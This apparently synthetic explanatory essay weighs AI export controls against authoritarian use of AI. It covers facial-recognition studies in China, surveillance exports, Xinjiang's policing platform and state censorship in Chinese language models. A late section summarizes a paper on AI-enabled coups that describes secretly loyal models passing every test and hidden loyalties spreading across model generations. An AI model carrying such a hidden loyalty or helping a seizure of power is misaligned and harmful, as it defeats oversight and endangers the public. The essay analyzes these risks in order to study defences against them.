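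Commey models the time each group takes to find a substitute as random, with a constant chance of success at every moment. In his baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. These averages are assumed rather than measured, but they show how demanding the condition can be. At the adversaries' rate, the chance of finding a substitute within one year is about 61%. Using that as q in the example makes 20q about 12, so a one-year delay would be worse than immediate spread even if the controls cost nothing. For a six-month delay, the chance is about 38%, and the delay meets the condition if it costs less than about 2.4.

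The comparison understates the value of controls because it counts every leak as doing the full damage. A smuggled copy may reach fewer people, arrive late or run on too few chips. Controls may also delay a technology long enough for defences to be developed, even if they cannot keep it back for good. Bostrom argues more generally that even if dangerous and protective inventions will all arrive eventually, it matters whether the protective ones arrive first.

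### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a more general argument for acting before the evidence is complete. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

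Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. He expects that if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, the secret would have leaked and many cities would have been destroyed. He puts forward the hypothesis, without claiming that it is true, that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another.

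He also explains why people can't wait for a danger to become obvious. Governments need years to negotiate an agreement and set up the institutions to enforce it, and a single country can delay the others. They may have much less time than that. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

A rival who refuses to wait makes caution harder. Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. In the worked example, waiting loses much of its value if someone else can take the irreversible step first.

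The argument supports early action against dangerous spread, but not against spread to authoritarian states in particular. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A peaceful and productive dictatorship would not count as devastation, however long it lasted.

Bostrom's remedies could even help such a regime. One is surveillance thorough enough to stop any individual who prepares an act of mass destruction. Another is a global authority that can impose its decisions on every state, which for his purposes could be a single dominant superpower. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government guided by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these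 risks. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he questions whether the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

### When the controls are permanent too

The strongest objection to the case for waiting is that controls may also be irreversible. The case assumes that a government can lift its controls and be back where it started. If it can't, option value no longer clearly favours controls.

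Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analyses the same problem for pollution. Permanent environmental damage is a reason to act early, but a policy can also require spending that nobody can recover, such as on new equipment for power stations, which is a reason to wait. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* likewise finds that the two have opposite effects on when to act.

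Pindyck's model shows how strong the second effect can be. Uncertainty multiplies the level of damage at which the government should act by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows. If the discount rate is 4% a year and the cost of pollution has no trend but typically fluctuates by 20% a year, γ is 2 and so is the multiplier. The government should then wait until the damage is twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify acting. This version assumes that the government can recover none of the policy's cost.

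Chip controls could have permanent effects. If they push a country to build its own chip industry, the factories will remain after the controls end, and the exporting states will have lost both the market and the ability to withhold chips in a later crisis. Governments that treat each other as enemies over technology may find it harder to agree on AI safety when they need to. The controls could also give one state a lead that it never has to give up.

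In the worked example, c should count all of any lasting loss, including the part after the controls end. Controls with a leak probability of 0.2 and a temporary loss of 3 pass the test, because 4 + 3 is less than 10. If they also cause a lasting loss of 4, the total rises to 11 and they fail.

Supporters of controls can reply that a rival might have built its own chip industry anyway, so only the growth that the controls caused or hastened counts against them. For China, that has to be judged from the record since 2022. Supporters can also reply that permanently losing an export market is a much smaller loss than permanent tyranny, so it should not cancel out the case for caution merely because both are permanent.

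Governments can make controls easier to reverse by giving them expiry dates or by licensing sales case by case. This helps the exporter more than it reassures the buyer, who knows that Washington can revoke a licence at any time and so still has a reason to develop its own supply. A control can therefore have lasting effects even when the law behind it is easy to repeal.

Lost cooperation is harder to assess. Rival governments can negotiate about one danger while restricting trade because of another, and they may be able to bargain by offering to relax controls. But rebuilding trust can take much longer than repealing a regulation.

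The replies are weakest against the danger that the controls would let one state dominate permanently. That danger is smaller if the controls leave advanced AI with several democracies rather than one, and free sale would not guarantee a balance of power either. But permanent domination by one state is the same kind of loss that the controls aim to prevent, so it cannot be treated as small. If the controls carried a 0.1 probability of a loss of 100, that would add 10 to their expected loss and cancel the whole advantage of waiting.

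### What can be recalled

The argument for waiting is stronger for some things than for others. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far an effect fades once people stop sustaining it and how far they could undo it if they tried. The table applies both measures to the things that can spread, starting with the hardest to recall.

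| What has spread | What the supplier can still do | What happens without the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Nothing | They last, and others can rediscover them |
| Published weights | Nothing about existing copies | The model keeps its abilities but falls behind newer ones |
| Trained people | Offer them work elsewhere | Their skills date, but they teach others |
| Factories | Withhold parts, service and new machines | They run for years and may find other suppliers |
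| Chips | Refuse replacements | They age and wear out |
| Rented compute | End the contract | The customer keeps any models it has trained and copied |
| Access to a hosted model | Close the account | The customer keeps the answers it has collected |

Ideas rank above weights because, as Bostrom notes, suppressing information doesn't prevent others from discovering it independently. The middle of the ranking is less certain. Trained people may emigrate, and a factory that depends on one foreign supplier for spare parts could stop working sooner than a stock of chips.

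Suppose the supplier in the worked example has a probability r of withdrawing a harmful technology before it does damage. Spreading now is then worth 20r − 2. For published weights, r is close to zero and the value stays near −2. If r is 0.9, as it might be for a hosted model, spreading now is worth 16, twice as much as waiting behind controls that work perfectly and have no downsides. The two choices are equal when r is one half.

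Withdrawing the technology does not undo what the customer has already done with it. A government that has used a hosted model for a year to identify its opponents still has their names after the provider closes the account.

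## Statistical studies of surveillance AI, unrest and trade

The option-value example assumed a probability that AI would do harm, because nobody has measured one. Economists have measured a narrower effect, that of police use of facial recognition on local protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this in China in *AI-tocracy*. They concluded that the technology helps the government keep order and that the government's purchases in turn improve the technology. They call a regime sustained by this cycle an "AI-tocracy".

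### Purchases after unrest

The study drew on GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports, for 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. It also used finance ministry records of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The economists matched these contracts with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

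They then compared each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with itself over time, after allowing for changes that affected the whole country. Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from their average), purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations and purchases of high-resolution cameras by about 0.4. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

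A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits were desk staff. This is modest evidence that rulers can replace some of the people they depend on for repression, though the departments still needed officers on the street who would obey orders.

### How the weather method works

It is harder to find out whether the technology then reduces unrest. Police buy most of it where unrest is common, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Researchers cannot run the experiment that would settle the question, because they cannot assign protests or police equipment at random.

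Economists often deal with this problem by looking for an outside event that changes one variable by chance. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, because a thunderstorm may keep people from gathering and its timing does not depend on what the local police have bought or plan to buy. If one city has a storm and another does not, the resulting difference in unrest is close to random.

The economists began by predicting unrest from 18 daily weather measurements, including rain, thunder, wind speed and visibility. They used LASSO, a statistical procedure that keeps the most useful predictors from a long list, to choose the combinations that worked best. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, because on most days nobody is ready to protest, whatever the weather. They therefore also considered whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day, as a sign that people might be ready.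 They added up the daily predictions to estimate how much unrest to expect in each prefecture each quarter, given its weather.

When unrest predicted from the weather replaced actual unrest in the analysis, purchases of facial recognition still rose in the following quarter, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This supports the view that unrest causes the purchases, provided the weather affects purchases only through unrest. Bad weather might also harm the local economy and shrink police budgets, but accounting for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result.

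### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

The economists used the same prediction to compare prefectures where the weather was equally favourable to unrest but the police had different amounts of facial recognition. Where the police had an average amount, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more of the technology, the same rise increased unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

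The reduction was more than half where police had large stocks of both facial recognition and cameras, while cameras alone had no detectable effect. A government with cameras and a good database may therefore still gain a lot from software that analyses the pictures.

As a placebo test, the study also examined facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and state banks, where no effect was expected. If well-run prefectures simply had more technology and less unrest, these purchases should show the same pattern as police purchases. Their estimated reduction was about a fifth as large and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither earlier unrest nor local leaders' promotion prospects explained the result for the police.

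Beraja told MIT News that the findings suggest the technology "is effective in chilling unrest" (Dizikes, 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*). That is a fair reading, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the main estimate runs from practically no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half.

The method also has a gap, because the weather makes unrest vary by chance but not the police's stock of technology. A police force that buys a lot of facial recognition may also recruit more informers or detain more organisers. The economists allowed for police hiring and found nearly the same effect, but unofficial helpers are harder to count. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an analysis from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), points out that the Chinese Communist Party's control also rests on neighbourhood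 committees, local officials and other people who have long been part of everyday life.

### Effects on the companies

In the other half of the cycle, police contracts help the companies develop software. A contract brings a company money and may give it access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which it can use to train better software. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first public security contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers.

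Winning any government contract might help a company, so the economists also compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a different kind of agency in a prefecture with as much unrest. The security contracts still led to about ten more products. When the economists accounted for the size of the company and the contract, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant, although it was significant when they used the weather to identify prefectures with unrest. The results held when they left out contracts from Xinjiang, a region under especially heavy surveillance.

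Companies with these security contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, but only about 1% of them sold anything abroad between 2014 and 2021.

These findings weaken the argument that dictatorships fall behind because they stifle innovation. In this industry, repression created demand and supplied data. But the study covers only facial recognition, and Beraja and colleagues say they cannot tell whether its growth came at the expense of other kinds of AI. They also accept that the cycle may not last, because an autocrat can still seize a successful company or frighten its owners.

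### From local protest to the survival of a regime

Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to the state's power to coerce. They explicitly do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its progress in AI mainly to repression. The distinction matters because local protest rarely threatens the Party. PRIO notes that Chinese people still protest about land seizures, unpaid wages, pollution and local corruption, and that a movement against lockdowns arose in 2022 despite the surveillance.

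In the earlier invented example of a regime's survival, if facial recognition reduced the risk of revolt by a quarter, the regime's chance of lasting a century would rise only from 13% to about 15%. Even this may overstate the effect, because a technology that discourages a wage protest may do much less against a national uprising.

Suppressing small protests could harm the central government. Some scholars believe that local unrest helps Beijing discover what local officials are hiding. If police use AI to prevent protests, the grievances remain, but the leadership may hear less about them.

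*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that any system that predicts who will cause trouble faces a trade-off in setting its threshold for action. A low threshold leads police to harass harmless people and create resentment, while a high one leads them to miss real opponents. The article describes China as swinging between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. More accurate AI would make both errors less common, so this objection should weaken as the technology improves. It will probably remain strongest for coups and conspiracies, which are so rare that a system has few past cases to learn from.

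The counts of unrest may also be wrong. On average, only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for material aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. Random errors in the counts would tend to hide an effect, but systematic errors could make unrest seem to fall when it had not, for example if police with more facial recognition were also better at keeping protests out of the news.

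Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that a separate count from Radio Free Asia shows very similar levels. They also find the same pattern for protests, demands and threats, although some of these are more politically sensitive than others. This evidence makes it unlikely that censorship explains the whole effect, but it could still explain part of it, especially since the effect could be small.

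The study is limited as evidence for controls because it covers older technology. The police bought these systems between 2013 and 2019, before today's frontier models existed. The sellers were Chinese companies, which held the top four places in an American government ranking of facial-recognition accuracy, so withholding American models would not have kept the technology from the police.

Newer systems may have larger effects. *O estado de vigilancia impulsionado por ia da china* (2025), the Portuguese translation of another Journal of Democracy article, reports that large language models are taking over from the human officers in command centres who direct police units. This is closer to the automation that writers on lock-in have in mind, but the data in *AI-tocracy* end too early to measure it.

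### Who sells surveillance AI and who buys it

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, revised 2025) tracks where the technology is sold, using announcements of international deals from company websites and news reports. It found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold to 136. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The paper compares countries by number of deals rather than by value because prices were available for only about 5% of deals.

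Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies, which the economists divided by a standard rating of political systems. The lower-rated group includes weak democracies as well as autocracies, so it is broader than the set of authoritarian states that controls are meant to reach. The table gives the average number of deals per buying country.

| Buying countries | From all sellers | From China | From the United States |
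|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought about twice as many surveillance AI systems as autocracies and weak democracies did. Purchases by autocracies and weak democracies stand out only because they were higher than one would expect from those countries' low imports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics.

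Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was also 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a country in the lower group than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern. One possible reason is that American companies held back. Three of the 23 in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had published policies restricting such sales. But the pattern in China's sales also appears, though less strongly, in deals from before 2018, when the first of these policies came out. Chinese aid does not explain the pattern either.

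China was still the supplier in only about a quarter of the deals where the buyer was an autocracy or weak democracy, and China and the United States together supplied about a third. A government that one supplier refuses can often find another. This makes controls on surveillance products much harder to enforce than controls on the most advanced chips, which few companies can make.

### Imports, unrest and weaker elections

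Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest raised the chance of a purchase by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the control variables. The lowest estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the others barely meet it. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases of surveillance AI from the United States.

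Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that unrest leads governments to buy, since purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest. But the data are yearly, so they cannot show whether the unrest or the purchase came first within a year. The definition of unrest is also broader than in the study of China. The data include 18.4 million events worldwide, among them investigations, sanctions and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

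Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during times of unrest. They suggest that rulers' decisions to tighten control led to both the purchases and the decline, and they do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. A president who fears losing power may order cameras, harass the opposition and take over television stations in the same few years, and elections would get worse even if the cameras had no effect.

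Other results in the paper support this caution. Governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, as one would expect if they were using every available means to strengthen their hold on power. Elections declined by a similar amount where governments had bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less precise. The cause of the decline is therefore probably not specific to Chinese technology.

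The paper also compares how often these countries later became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 that had imported more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, only one did, compared with five of the 23 that had imported less. This is the closest either paper comes to measuring regime survival, but six cases are very few. If the six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, there would be about an 11% chance of one or none occurring among the heavy importers. The heavy importers may also have already been more determined to keep power.

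### Whether technology exports a political system

Many American officials and commentators say that China is exporting authoritarianism itself. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) examines a well-known example, the Chinese company Huawei's proposal to a United Nations agency for a new basic internet protocol called New IP. The press reported in 2020 that New IP would build censorship and tracking into the network. Mueller and Yoo find it equally plausible that Huawei wanted to sell equipment for future industrial networks. China already controls its internet thoroughly through licensing, real-name registration and pressure on companies, so it did not need a new protocol for that. Other governments objected to the proposal, and it failed.

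The political scientist Jeffrey Ding takes up their argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). He quotes them as saying that the idea of exporting authoritarian values through internet infrastructure "warrants greater skepticism". They compare it to the earlier American belief, which proved wrong, that the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. They see no more reason to expect a state-controlled internet to change governments that are not already repressive into repressive ones. Ding extends the point to AI, and considers it a big leap to conclude that repression will become entrenched around the world if China keeps pace in the technology.

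Their argument is a good answer to the claim that exporting equipment also spreads the seller's ideology. It is a weaker answer to the concern that Chinese help will make a dictator who already wants to repress people better at it. The seller's motives make little difference to the people he rules.

Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, studied the effects of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a large enough project, they used countries that had received none to estimate what would have happened without it. In autocracies, Huawei's projects increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website blocking and punishment of people for what they wrote online. Carter and Carter found none of these effects on average in democracies.

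This agrees with Mueller and Yoo about countries that are not already authoritarian, but it also supports the fear that Chinese technology makes existing autocracies more repressive. Carter and Carter differ from Beraja and colleagues on which countries buy the technology, finding that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects after accounting for population, income and earlier Chinese aid. Both results can be true because most Huawei projects were general telecommunications networks, which every government wants, while facial recognition has a narrower use.

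The study measures repression using expert ratings from the V-Dem Institute. This is a weakness, because an expert who knows that a dictator has signed a contract with Huawei may rate the country as more repressive for that reason. Secret contracts would bias the result in the opposite direction, because some countries in the comparison group would have had Huawei's equipment.

The average for democracies also hides differences among them. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, Stanford CDDRL's summary of the study, singles out India, which shuts down the internet more often than almost any other country. Democracies whose elected leaders have weakened courts and civil society seem more likely to use Huawei's technology for shutdowns or for monitoring the media, but are unlikely to use it to block websites or arrest people for what they do online.

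## What governments do with AI now, in autocracies and democracies

Procurement records show which police forces bought facial recognition, but not how officers used it. Leaked files, reverse-engineered software and tests of language models fill part of that gap. The fullest evidence concerns the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live.

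### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Officers use a phone app to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examines a November 2017 version of the app, which the organisation obtained and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered. The researchers did not log in, so they saw how the app works but not the central system behind it.

Officers enter personal details into the app, including blood type, political affiliation, car colour and height to the centimetre. The platform links these details to the person's national identity number. It also collects data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations and parcel deliveries, and from devices that detect nearby phones and computers.

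The platform flags people who use a phone registered in someone else's name, consume more electricity than normal or leave their home area without police permission. Having a relative with a new phone number can also lead to an investigation. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. Most of the criteria don't mention religion or ethnicity, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that some cameras feeding the platform run software designed to detect Uyghurs.

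When the platform flags someone, it sends an officer an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person or their relatives about travel and foreign contacts, may search their phone, and records whether the person needs further investigation. The consequences range from a ban on entering public places to detention in a camp.

According to leaked police bulletins from June 2017, published by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, the platform produced 24,412 names in one week. Police detained about two-thirds of these people, sending 15,683 to internment camps and formally arresting 706. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Police could not find some of the rest, and others had died but someone else was still using their identity cards. The Chinese government calls the documents fabricated and the camps vocational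 training centres. A specialist in classified Chinese documents who examined them for ICIJ considered them authentic.

The technology behind these detentions was fairly crude. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appeared to run on simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. The government had little need for accurate predictions because it was willing to intern thousands of harmless people.

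The platform also needed a lot of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red with exhaustion from the work the platform created. Even with AI, the state still depended on its officials in 2017, but the app helped superiors control them by scoring them on their tasks and recording their location whenever they submitted information. This matters for the theory of lock-in, which depends heavily on whether a ruler's enforcers obey him.

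### Censorship inside language models

Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must register services with the internet regulator before launching them to the public. By November 2025 they had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

*The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), describes how a national standard turns the political requirement into quotas. Developers must test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of questions on forbidden topics, but fewer than 5% of questions it is supposed to answer. A companion set of test questions classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

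For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

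The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove regulation caused the refusals.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models more precisely. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign country and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. One model, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. American models showed a weaker pattern, refusing 23% of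 the requests about China and none about the foreign country.

The Chinese models also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express an opinion (60% against 33%). They refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

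When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. One reason is that 23% of the models' Chinese answers deflected the question without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals therefore makes the models look more open than they are.

Chinese AI models can remain censored when they run outside China. Ryan and colleagues gave Chinese models politically sensitive photographs, such as images of the Tiananmen Square protests, and some of the models refused to describe them even when US companies hosted the models. This suggests that at least part of the censorship is in the weights. A foreign company that downloads such a model may therefore import Beijing's restrictions unknowingly, although it can retrain the model.

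Chinese state media can also affect models made in other countries, because developers train them on text from the internet. Export controls do not prevent this. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus as examples.

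This kind of censorship may harm the Party. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise the government even when nobody was trying to organise anything. Liu and colleagues point out that authoritarian rulers often tolerate such criticism because they learn about corruption and failed policies from it. A model that blocks it adds to the problem of misinformed rulers.

### Monitoring, courts and propaganda

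Language models give the Chinese state some abilities that used to be expensive. Ryan and colleagues report that the state is developing, and in some cases testing, systems that analyse public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication in those languages. Most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle these languages too poorly for the task. Companies have little reason to improve their models for so few customers, so the state is paying for the work.

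AI now does much of the routine work of online censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller companies systems that find and delete banned material within seconds. But companies still want human censors for the cultural and political judgement that software lacks, according to Ryan and colleagues' review of more than 100 job advertisements. Beijing is also urging courts to use AI to recommend verdicts and sentences, which could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

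China's official AI policy also includes propaganda. A government plan from August 2025 calls for strengthening the ability to lead public opinion and for AI systems that amplify "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content. CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with Ryan, warns that these tools will affect civic life in other countries as China exports them.

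AI companies sometimes see this activity. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with code and sales material for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. OpenAI would not have seen these requests if the users had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

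### Facial recognition in the Moscow metro

The Russian authorities presented Sfera, the Moscow metro's facial-recognition system, as a modern way to pay fares. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes how police came to use it against protesters. By 2022 they had used it to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun. A 2022 law restricts how organisations handle biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face scan) but exempts the police and intelligence services.

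Cases like these show how governments use AI and often what they want from it, but not whether a regime would fall sooner without it. Nobody knows whether the people arrested before a holiday would have protested, or whether their protest would have endangered the government. The Chinese embassy in London credited the government's measures in Xinjiang with three years free of terrorist attacks. But those measures included mass internment, checkpoints and home visits, and there is no otherwise identical region without the platform to compare Xinjiang with.

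### Six systems compared

*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares the Chinese and Russian systems with four from democracies. It follows each one through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage the researchers looked for features that further any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule:

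- **Coercive capacity:** the executive gains more power to use or threaten force.
- **Accountability erosion:** oversight becomes weaker or disappears.
- **Symbolic safeguards:** checks exist on paper but restrain nobody.
- **Information control:** the state monopolises or manipulates information, including through invasive surveillance.
- **Anticipatory repression:** the authorities act against people before they have done anything.
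- **Boundary control:** the state excludes particular groups, especially minorities, from rights and political life.

| System | Country | Purpose | A problem the researchers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP | China | Policing in Xinjiang | Police detain people on arbitrary grounds |
| Sfera | Russia | Metro payments | Police use it to arrest protesters |
| Lavender | Israel | Choosing military targets in Gaza | Analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target |
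| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers decide for themselves what use is proportionate |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Tracking number plates | Officers give vague reasons for searches |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

The researchers found many of the same features in autocracies and democracies, in different combinations, though they had expected the features to vary significantly between types of regime. Agencies merged large datasets, police reused records that people had supplied for other purposes, laws exempted the security services, and staff skipped required checks. None of this requires advanced AI. The Xinjiang platform relied largely on simple rules, and Lavender misidentified about one person in ten.

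But the researchers looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work, which makes democracies and autocracies look more alike than they are. They also did not account for scale, although a biased pilot in Amsterdam is very different from the internment of more than 15,000 people in a week. In *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, Bernard (2026) sees a partial pattern by regime. Information control and anticipatory repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones. The study therefore shows that democracies build systems a future authoritarian government could use, but not that they already use them as autocracies do.

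### How a few people could seize power in a democracy

Critics of a policy aimed only at authoritarian states argue that the real danger is concentrated power, wherever it arises. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

The first way AI could help create a new dictatorship is by replacing soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to one leader, such as a president who wants to stay in office illegally. The theory of lock-in describes the same mechanism in existing dictatorships.

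Secret loyalty is harder to notice, because someone at an AI company could train a model to serve him while it behaves normally in every test. If the armed forces then bought robots that ran on the model, he could turn the robots against the government. Developers also use existing models to help build new ones, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.

Finally, a few people in a company or government could have sole access to AI far more capable than any other. They could use it to develop weapons, plan strategy, influence the public and break into computer systems, until nobody was strong enough to stop them. Rapid recursive self-improvement would make this more likely, because it could turn a small lead into a large one.

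Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers stop their models from helping with such plans, audit them for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

No known coup has followed any of these routes, and each requires AI that can do the work of many soldiers, officials or experts with little help. Export controls would not prevent such a coup, and could make exclusive access easier to obtain by leaving the best models with fewer companies. But the proposed remedies spread power among legislators, courts, agencies and competing companies at home, which does not require selling anything to an authoritarian state. The argument therefore supports adding domestic safeguards to export controls more than it supports abandoning the controls.

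### Whether democracies can reverse misuse

Defenders of a policy focused on authoritarian states reply that courts, elections and a free press make misuse of AI easier to reverse in a democracy. Surveillance in the United States is a hard test of this claim.

Flock Safety, a private company, has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Its customers, which include police forces, businesses and residents' associations, own the data their cameras collect. Federal agencies can get around state privacy laws through informal arrangements with local police and private owners. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas police officer had used cameras nationwide to search for a woman who had had an abortion. Bernard also mentions recent scrutiny of tools that help the immigration service choose people to deport.

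Journalists could investigate and publish these cases, which they could not safely have done in Xinjiang. Yet Flock's network is still growing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* explains that no single decision could dismantle it because responsibility is spread across the company, the police and private customers.

Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck in a pilot, let outsiders evaluate it, and abandoned it after audits found bias and the results were worse than the existing method's. One public body was responsible, and it had evidence to justify the decision. Israel may also have stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure, but this is unconfirmed. The British vans and both systems in autocracies are still spreading.

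The four democracies had one confirmed reversal and the two autocracies had none. These numbers are too small to establish a difference in rates, but the cases show why democratic institutions help. Human Rights Watch exposed the Xinjiang platform in detail, and no court, opposition party or newspaper in China was free to act on its findings. In a democracy, the same evidence can lead to a lawsuit or a mayor's defeat in an election, although neither is certain.

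This reply is less convincing against the risk of a coup, because whoever used AI to seize power would also control the courts and elections that were supposed to correct the abuse. It is also weaker if an elected government undermines those institutions first, and the V-Dem Institute's recent rating of the United States makes that danger harder to dismiss.

### Defences that do not depend on stopping spread

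*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of technical defence that would still be useful after advanced AI had spread. The first is privacy protection. An agency can add random noise to its statistics so that nobody can identify an individual in them, or train a model on many separate devices without collecting the data in one place. The second is interpretability, or methods for finding out why a model reached a decision, so that a person it has flagged can challenge the result. The third is tools that people can use themselves, for example to make their photographs harder for facial recognition to match.

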